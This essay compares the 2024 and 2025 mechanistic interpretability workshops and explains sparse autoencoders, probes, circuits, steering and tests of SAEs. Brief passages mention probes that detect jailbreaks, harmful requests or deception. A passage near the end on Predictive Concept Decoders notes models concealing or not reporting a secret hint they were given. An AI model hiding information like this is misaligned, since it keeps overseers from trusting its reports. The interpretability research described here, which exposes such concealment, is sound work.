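# The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025, compared with the first edition at ICML 2024

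## The first workshop, in Vienna in 2024, and the ideas behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. Weights are the numbers set by training, and activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Training adjusts a language model's weights until it predicts text well, but no one writes or knows the procedure the model ends up using to continue a sentence. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure from the weights and activations. They held their first workshop at a major machine-learning conference on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. A second followed at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025.

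### Features, superposition, circuits, probes and steering

Today's language models use networks called transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a list of numbers for each token, called its activation, through a stack of layers. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and researchers often take it to be a direction in this space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a direction for Arabic script in a small language model. The activation points strongly along this direction when the text is in Arabic, Farsi or Urdu, and hardly at all otherwise.

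A single neuron, which is one number in the list, is often a poor place to look for features. In the same small model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features overlap.

For example, three features can share a flat plane if each has its own arrow of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two. When only the first feature is present, the activation measures 1 along its arrow and −0.5 along the others, and a network that treats negative values as zero gets the right answer. When two features are present at once, each measures only 0.5 instead of 1, and errors begin to appear. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. Features that represent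 languages fit this well, because a sentence is rarely in both Arabic and Korean.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out a behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) summarises the mechanism as copying the name that has occurred only once.

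A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen concept. To find out whether a chess-playing model represents the board, researchers can collect activations from many games, label each by whether a knight stands on f3, and fit a weight for each activation dimension so that the weighted sum is high when the knight is there.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Bricken and colleagues did something equivalent when they held their model's Arabic feature at its highest observed value. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, and it continued in Arabic script.

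### The sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features drawn from a large dictionary, and nobody tells it in advance what those features should be. It takes one activation vector x at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here b and c are learned offsets, and W is a table of weights with one row for each feature in the dictionary. Each row gives a score for how strongly its feature seems to be present. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

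x̂ = Df + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, each of length one, and the decoder adds them up in proportion to their strengths. Training then adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reproduce activations from any mix of features, but if λ were too large, the SAE would set every strength to zero. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

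Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count changes in whole-number jumps, which give training no slope to follow. The sum of the features' strengths is a workable substitute, but it pushes the strengths below the values that would rebuild the activation best, as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes.

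The encoder has to recover thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers, which is like solving for more unknowns than there are equations. This is feasible only because nearly all of the strengths are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, makes the same link to superposition, arguing that if a network can pack its features together only because they are sparse, then a search for sparse combinations may be able to separate them.

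Bricken and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of the idea. They collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, concentrating on one with 4,096. One feature they counted as a success responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. Deleting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

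They had also tried the main alternative, training networks without superposition, and concluded that it could not work for language models. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common situations each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two situations, even without superposition.

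SAEs needed no labels, could run on very large amounts of data, and turned unreadable neurons into features that people could name. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short summary of the work, called it "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". In the paper itself, Bricken and colleagues were more guarded. They wrote that they had picked their detailed examples for ease of analysis, and that they had looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but had not found a satisfactory one. They relied partly on reading through features and judging whether they made sense.

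### What the Vienna organisers asked for

A conference workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject, run by its own organisers alongside the main programme. Review is light, and the papers are non-archival, so authors can still publish them at a full conference or in a journal. ICML held its 2024 workshops on the two days after the main conference.

On the workshop's ICML 2024 website, the organisers invited papers of four or eight pages by 29 May and promised decisions by 23 June. Reviewers did not know the authors' names and did not have to read appendices. The organisers accepted 93 papers. The call named six topics:

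- Techniques: new methods, and ways to judge or benchmark existing ones.
- Exploratory analysis: close qualitative study of components and circuits, in the manner of biology.
- Decoding superposition: work on the hypothesis itself and on tools such as SAEs.
- Applications: uses on real problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and hallucinations.
- Scaling and automation: ways to depend less on slow and subjective human labour.
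- Basic science: open questions such as whether different models learn the same features.

The organisers especially encouraged work on SAEs. In their notes on superposition, they were "particularly excited to see work building on recent successes using dictionary learning" and suggested studying the dictionaries, using them to find circuits, and training them better.

The same page contains most of the objections that critics would press over the following year and a half. Under applications, the organisers asked where mechanistic interpretability adds value in a fair comparison with linear probes or fine-tuning (further training of the model on chosen examples). In the longer discussion notes, they acknowledged the complaint that the field works on cherry-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases where its methods win a "fair fight" against strong non-mechanistic baselines. They welcomed rigorous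 negative results, and warned of convincing but spurious explanations and of model edits with unintended side effects. Under basic science, they even asked, "Are circuits and features even the right way to think about models?" The people who promoted SAEs in 2024 had therefore already written down the test the method would have to pass, so the later doubts about it were not a reversal forced on the field from outside.

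Another aim was social. The organisers described "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different notation and terminology, and hoped to bring them into one room. The organising committee was already mixed: Fazl Barez of Oxford, Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin of Berkeley, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Google Research, Atticus Geiger of the research group Pr(Ai)²R, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Max Tegmark of MIT. (The conference's official entry, Barez, Chan and colleagues' *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, omits Geiger.)

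David Bau of Northeastern University gave the opening talk. Asma Ghandeharioun, whose Patchscopes method the call cites as a technique for studying activations, spoke in the afternoon, and Chris Olah of Anthropic closed the programme by video link. The day also included oral presentations, two poster sessions and an hour-long panel with Naomi Saphra of Harvard, Stella Biderman of the open-research group EleutherAI, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Geiger.

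*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey published six months after the workshop, has a long author list that mixes people from companies, universities and non-profits. It includes four of the seven Vienna organisers, along with Bau, Biderman and Conmy. Many of these people would probably have worked together anyway, so it is hard to say how much the one-day workshop did to bring the two circles together.

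### The five prize-winning papers

The top two prizes went to work on what activations encode. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) won the first prize of $1,000 for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which studies how a model represents hierarchies such as dog, mammal and animal. They required that adding the vector for "animal" to an activation make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds. From this they proved that, after a suitable transformation of the space, the "animal" vector is at right angles to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. They also proved that the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. The vectors for a set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a solid shape.

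Park and colleagues then estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model, using the hierarchy in the lexical database WordNet. The geometry of these vectors matched the theory. They studied only the model's last step, which produces the next word.

A later forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, disputed the paper's thesis about right angles and solid shapes on both empirical and theoretical grounds. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical pattern is real and robust, but it replaces much of the original explanation, attributing the pattern to how often words appear near one another in text. On this account, the angles need not be exactly 90 degrees.

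Huang and colleagues won second prize for a method of interpreting an activation without choosing a concept first. They train a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation as the one under study, keep those within a set distance, and look for what they have in common. If all the sentences they keep have John as the subject and differ in everything else, the activation encodes "the subject is John". They tried this on a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. Partway through the first layer, the activation for a string with three g's was still close to those for strings with four. By the end of that layer, it was close only to those for other strings with three. In the next layer, the activation still encoded the count but had mostly lost the identity of the letter, which was no longer needed. Interventions on the model confirmed this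 sequence. The researcher still has to choose the distance, and that choice affects what the activation appears to encode.

The other three winners examined the field's own methods. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), which came third, turned the idea of a circuit into strict statistical tests. Researchers run a circuit alone by keeping the signals that pass inside it and replacing the rest, for instance with values recorded on an altered input. For a model completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered input might replace 1973 with 1901, so that nothing outside the circuit indicates that the answer must be later than 73. An ideal circuit should then do the task as well as the full model. If the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be independent of the full model's. The circuit should also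 contain no connection that could be deleted without loss.

Two circuits that programmers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests, but none of the four that researchers had found in trained transformers did. The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, passed two, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed one. The Mary-and-John circuit and the one for later dates passed none. The tests were demanding, and Shi and colleagues stress that the four circuits are far from random pieces of the network. Still, published papers used "circuit" more loosely than the definition suggests.

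Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which received an honourable mention, gives reasons to expect this kind of trouble. Most circuit research changes one component and checks whether the output changes. If two components are each enough to produce the behaviour, changing either one alone has no effect, and the test misses both. A separate problem is that causal dependence does not always carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, yet the boulder did not cause the survival. Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will usually fail to carry through in the same way, so a method that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will miss the earlier steps that lead to those components.

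Earlier work on one small model had found a feature that continues numbered lists but nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature as the target instead of the output and found the missing steps, which were detectors for single numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for rising sequences. The drawback is a much larger graph, because keeping every local link soon produces more than anyone can read.

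The second honourable mention was the only prize for a paper mainly about SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues addressed a question that Bricken and colleagues had left open, which was how to tell whether an SAE is good. They used models trained only on move lists from chess or Othello games. These models represent the board internally, so a good SAE should find a known set of features. Their coverage metric measures how well the best single SAE feature detects each fact such as "this piece is on this square", averaged over all these facts. Their reconstruction metric measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from features that are reliable when active. Both run from 0 to 1.

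| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the first two rows shows that SAEs pick up structure the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues also improved SAE training with a penalty that gradually shifts from the sum of feature strengths towards a count of active features. But the probes did better on every measure, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not capture all the information in the model's activations. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they train on labels for the exact facts being tested, while SAEs train without labels. However, a researcher who already knows which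 property matters can usually get labels, and for that purpose the probes worked better in both games.

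## The second workshop, in San Diego in 2025: its call, papers and talks

The second workshop took place in San Diego on Sunday 7 December 2025, the last day of NeurIPS and a little over sixteen months after the first workshop in Vienna. More than 600 people attended, according to Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition. Lee helped organise the San Diego workshop, so the figure is not an independent count.

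Critics questioned for much of 2025 whether SAEs were worth the effort. Days before the workshop, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that matter directly for safety.

### The call for papers

The organisers of the 2025 workshop sent out their call on 13 July, asking for short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine by 22 August. Long papers could run a page longer than in Vienna, probably just to match the host conference's format. The organisers would consider any paper that argued convincingly that it furthered the field, by which they meant advancing "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". When submissions opened on 5 August, they added that they took "an expansive view" of what furthering the field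 could mean, and that they welcomed papers already under review for the main NeurIPS conference.

This is only slightly broader than the Vienna call, which listed six topics and then invited anything else that convincingly moved the field forward. In their Alignment Forum announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the organisers also welcomed "anything that brings us closer to a principled understanding of model internals", including work outside "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, so a good paper on linear probes would have qualified in either year.

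The organisers changed how they described the field. In 2024, the ICML workshop's website defined mechanistic interpretability as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms", often by finding circuits. The 2025 workshop's home page described it as using principled methods to analyse a model's weights and activations, and using the results to gain insight into the model's behaviour and underlying computation. The new description doesn't mention reverse engineering or circuits. It also lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a reason for the work, whereas the 2024 introduction referred more generally to undesirable behaviour. A probe that detects deception fits the 2025 description better than the 2024 one, even if it reveals little about the algorithm behind the deception. However, both texts are short introductions for a general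 conference audience, and the organisers may not have chosen every word carefully.

It is harder to tell whether the organisers were still as enthusiastic about SAEs as they had been in 2024. The 2025 emails name no methods and refer readers to a separate page for the topics. A short email would probably have left out SAEs in either year, so the omission is weak evidence that the organisers had become less enthusiastic. The emails also do not show which of the six Vienna topics stayed on the list.

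### The organisers and the size of the workshop

Five of the seven Vienna organisers returned: Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Neel Nanda and Kayo Yin. Mor Geva and Max Tegmark did not. The workshop's home page lists thirteen organisers and NeurIPS lists twelve. The NeurIPS list adds Sarah Wiegreffe but omits Jemima Jones, the operations lead, and Matthew Wearden, London director of the research training programme MATS.

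The newcomers came from several kinds of institution. Lee and Martin Wattenberg were at Harvard, Wattenberg also at Google DeepMind. Andy Arditi was a doctoral student at Northeastern University, and Anna Soligo at Imperial College London. Stefan Heimersheim worked at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, and Julius Adebayo had founded Guide Labs. In 2024 the organisers had complained that industry and academia worked in separate circles. In 2025 they described sizable communities in academia, industry and independent research, along with dedicated startups and "a rich ecosystem of tools and techniques".

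They still thought people needed help to meet. Three weeks before the event, Nanda sent an email, *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025), inviting researchers to add themselves to a public list so they could arrange meetings earlier in the week of the workshop.

| | Vienna, 2024 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Saturday 27 July | Sunday 7 December |
| Host conference | ICML | NeurIPS |
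| Maximum length of papers | 4 or 8 pages | 4 or 9 pages |
| Deadline for papers | 29 May | 22 August |
| From deadline to workshop | about 8 weeks | about 15 weeks |
| Scope | six topics, or anything else that moves the field forward | any work that uses internal states to understand networks |
| Organisers | 7 | 12 or 13, including 5 from Vienna |
| Invited talks | David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun, Chris Olah (remote) | Been Kim, Sarah Schwettmann, Chris Olah (remote) |
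| Submissions | more than 140 | not on the home page |
| Accepted papers | 93 | not on the home page |
| Attendance | not on the home page | more than 600 |

The Vienna figures imply that the organisers accepted at most about two thirds of submissions. Without matching figures for San Diego, it is unclear whether the second workshop was more selective or how much the number of papers grew.

### Some of the papers

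As in Vienna, there were two poster sessions, and the organisers chose some papers as spotlights. They had made at least some decisions by 22 September, the date of *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025), a short notice about a spotlight paper written with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo. NeurIPS's entry for the second session, *Posters (Session 2)* (2025), names no papers. Without a complete list of papers for each year, any percentages comparing their topics would be guesses. A presenter or a later paper mentioned each of the four papers below. They show some of the range of the work but are not a representative sample, and none is a prize paper.

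One attendee briefly described three of them in *NeurIPS 2025* (2025). The first connects superposition with adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. It argues that these attacks exploit the interference between overlapping features.

For example, five features could share a plane, with their arrows 72 degrees apart. A feature at full strength would then add about 0.31 to the reading of each of its two neighbours. An attacker who switches on both neighbours of an absent feature would raise its reading to about 0.62, and a network that counts anything above 0.5 as present would wrongly detect the feature. A large network has far more features, and many small overlaps could add up in the same way while each change to the input stays slight.

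The paper uses interference to explain two patterns. Some classes of input are easier to attack than others, which makes sense if the damage depends on which features happen to lie close together. Attacks designed for one network also often work on another, as they would if both networks had arranged their features alike. If this account is right, superposition makes models easier to fool as well as harder to interpret.

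The second paper shows how correlations in the data shape the arrangement of a network's features. In the simplest picture of superposition, interference is pure noise, so a network should spread its features as far apart as it can. Real features are correlated, however, and if two of them usually occur together, some overlap does little harm, because a raised reading for the second is usually correct when the first is present. The paper shows that these correlations also give rise to clusters of related meanings and to ordered circles, such as the months of the year in sequence around a ring, which resemble those seen in language models.

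This continues the subject of Vienna's first-prize paper on concept hierarchies but starts from the statistics of the data, as the 2026 work on word co-occurrence did. It also matters for SAEs, because an SAE's list of feature strengths doesn't show that twelve of the features form a ring. A researcher has to compare the features' directions to see that.

The third paper introduces ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen internal feature or bring out a chosen behaviour. Without the fluency requirement, a search can settle on nonsense that activates the feature strongly but reveals little about when the feature matters in ordinary use. The method that took second prize in Vienna also generated inputs.

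The fourth paper was about SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites it as "Bimodality of Sparse Autoencoder Features is Still There and Can Be Fixed". A quantity is bimodal when its values fall into two separate groups, and the title suggests that the paper treats this as a fault that can be fixed. So at least one group was still trying to repair SAEs after the criticism of early 2025, though one title isn't enough to tell how common such work was.

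### The three keynotes

Olah was the only speaker at both workshops, and he spoke remotely each time. The attendee who presented the three papers named his second talk, *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025), as a favourite and described it as an account of Anthropic's "interpretability journey".

Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave a talk titled *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability: 15 Years of Research in 15 Mins* (2025). The same attendee called the talk a brilliant summary. A Pareto frontier is the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. It is unclear from the title which qualities Kim had in mind.

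Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, gave a talk called *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). The conference page lists only the title, but eleven days later Huang, Choi, Schwettmann and colleagues published *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which uses the same phrase for its approach. The paper trains AI assistants to answer questions about another model's behaviour using that model's internal states. The assistant first translates these states into a short list of readable concepts, then answers from that list.

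Researchers have to find a use for an SAE's features after training it, whereas these assistants are trained "end-to-end", meaning that they learn from the start to answer questions about a model's behaviour correctly. Huang, Choi and colleagues found that the assistants became more accurate and more interpretable with more training. The assistants could also reveal things that the model concealed or failed to report, such as a secret hint it had been given. A later post, also called *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, presents the approach as an alternative to both sides of the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The talk may have covered similar material, but the post is not a record of it.

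The best account of the day's mood is *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, by another attendee, who spent all of Sunday at the workshop. According to this account, the main talks either discussed the difficulties mechanistic interpretability had been having, following Google DeepMind's update, or offered a counterpoint or a way forward. The attendee found this very interesting but "not the most uplifting vision". Speakers twice mentioned singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. They gave it as an example of ambitious work, in contrast to Google DeepMind's agenda.

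This is the impression of one attendee, who had just joined Timaeus, a company that works on singular learning theory, and so was likely to notice when the theory came up. The attendee also warns that it was hard to say what the prevailing view was. The post is good evidence that speakers discussed the pivot, but not of how many attendees agreed with it.

### The timing, and other reasons the two workshops might differ

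Doubts about SAEs were public well before the San Diego call for papers. At another NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024) promised to assess the evidence on how well SAEs worked and to cover "the biggest problems with them". More criticism followed early in 2025, so researchers who submitted to San Diego in August had months to take it into account.

The papers were due more than three months before the pivot post came out at the start of December, so they could not have been responses to it. Some were probably older, because the organisers accepted work already under review for the main conference. The attendee from Timaeus estimated that most research at NeurIPS was half a year out of date. The papers are therefore evidence of what researchers were working on in the summer of 2025 or earlier, while the talks show what speakers wanted to discuss in the first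 week of December.

The papers and the post could still share a cause. Google DeepMind's team said its pivot had happened "over the past year", so the change was under way when authors were writing their papers. Nanda also signed the July call on behalf of the committee. The organisers had used language similar to the August email's "expansive view" in 2024, when the field was far more optimistic about SAEs, so the phrase is weak evidence of an early pivot.

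Even complete lists of papers would not allow a direct comparison, because the two workshops drew from different groups of people. NeurIPS 2025 had about 29,000 attendees, was held on a different continent from the Vienna meeting, and had deadlines at a different time of year. Researchers could also submit their work to many other venues.

CogInterp, a workshop on the cognitive processes between a model's behaviour and its mechanisms, took place in San Diego on the same day. NeurIPS also held workshops that day on the geometry of neural representations, on reasoning in language models and on what transformers can compute. A paper on how a reasoning model solves problems could have been submitted to at least three of these workshops.

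Earlier in 2025, CVPR hosted a workshop for papers on image models, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), which included a study that used SAEs to analyze an image network. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) at ICML attracted applied work, including a benchmark, co-written by Heimersheim, for probes that detect deception. Kim and Schwettmann also spoke at ICML that summer, on different subjects from their San Diego talks. The regional workshop NEMI (2025) met in Boston on the day San Diego papers were due. BlackboxNLP (2025), a workshop on interpreting language models then in its eighth year, accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts for its November meeting in China.

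Some of these meetings do not publish formal proceedings, so authors can often present the same paper at more than one. The other venues would therefore have taken fewer papers away from San Diego than their number suggests. But they probably drew more papers from some topics than from others. If San Diego had few papers on vision or on deception probes, authors may have already presented their work on those topics elsewhere.

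A drop in SAE papers at the workshop, if there was one, could mean that researchers had lost interest, or that more prestigious venues were now accepting their work. "A is for Absorption", on how SAE features split and absorb one another, appeared in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites an SAE paper from the main programme of another leading 2025 conference and an SAE benchmark from BlackboxNLP.

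## What tests of sparse autoencoders found between the two workshops

At the time of the Vienna workshop, researchers mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt activations from a given number of active features. Early in 2025, several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and compared them with methods that need less compute. SAEs did worse in most of these comparisons. They did better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, though the other methods could sometimes do that too.

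Three of the Vienna organisers, who had asked for this kind of fair comparison, worked on the tests. Nanda and Tegmark co-wrote the largest study of probing, and Geiger co-wrote the main steering benchmark.

### Why a good reconstruction score was hard to interpret

Explained variance, a common measure of reconstruction, is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE reproduces. It is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 for a perfect copy. A new SAE design counted as progress if it explained more variance with the same number of active features.

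Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against, and a concept can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variance. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance could still completely miss a concept that accounts for 1%.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They made 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

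They also trained SAEs on real language models while forcing parts of each SAE to stay random or close to random. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, against 0.72 for normal ones. This shows that a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. It doesn't prove that normal SAEs learn nothing, because the restricted SAEs could still partly match real concepts. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real concept at right angles to that start.

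### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team picked a task with an obvious use in safety, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. In the 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes on activations from the chat model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, for instance because they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request.

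The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless disguises. They expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on unfamiliar prompts. Its AUROC was 1.0 on prompts like those it had trained on and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. (AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 SAE features fit the data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

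Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the original ones, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such simple concept. They said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but together with other negative results, it led them to lower the priority of basic SAE research while keeping SAEs as one tool among several.

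### What losing to a linear probe means

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, because a single task might suit one method by chance.

One of these tasks is to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The researchers run each labelled sentence through the model and train an ordinary probe on the activation at the last token. For an SAE probe, they first convert that activation into feature strengths, then keep the features that differ most between sentences with and without the phrase, and train the probe on only those features.

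One SAE feature, automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", scores 0.99 on this task by itself. Its score drops to 0.64 when the test sentences are in French, which means it ranks a sentence that mentions a living room above one that doesn't about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues tried translations into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The feature detected an English expression, which its label didn't show. An ordinary probe can use any information in the activation that survives translation. Across eight datasets with altered test examples, ordinary probes usually held up better than SAE probes.

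The researchers also asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had other tools. They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With SAE probes as an additional option, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on fresh test data fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when many labels were wrong.

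How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

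Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. A post by the same researchers, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor predictor of performance on the tasks people care about.

### Steering and the AxBench benchmark

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as concept detection. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. They had a language model score each steered response from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero.

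| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap method | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

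Much of the SAEs' difficulty in detecting concepts came from finding the right feature. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose it, the SAEs nearly caught up. They acknowledged that poor automatic labels partly explained the SAEs' results. But better selection did not improve steering. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, so a method that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. Prompting steered far better than both.

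### The replies from defenders of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to the complaint about labels. They matched SAE features to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With several of the Stack Exchange sites they used, SAE steering scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some SAE features steer well but doesn't establish that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept a user asks for.

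The SAEs in Google DeepMind's test might also have done worse than the ordinary probe because they were originally trained on general text rather than the model's own chat responses. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. More data of the same kind may not help much. For one small model, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a hundredfold increase in training data raised a single-feature probing score only from 0.719 to 0.735.

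Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features and found that size made relatively little difference to probing performance.

Sam Marks of Anthropic raised the more basic objection that the probing tests did not really test SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not help a probe work on unfamiliar data, because a rule built from a few clear concepts need not generalise better than one built from many. One of the post's authors replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. Another commenter suggested that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE could represent the model correctly and still score badly.

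These objections weaken the case that SAEs misdescribe the model, but someone with good labelled examples of harmful requests should still train an ordinary probe.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, offered a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for it. In discovery, the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to look for, and an SAE can list candidates without labels.

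Researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and picked out the features that predicted clicks. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model or using older methods of finding topics. In another study, researchers used a tool similar to an SAE to examine a model writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Further experiments confirmed that the model had selected the rhyme in advance.

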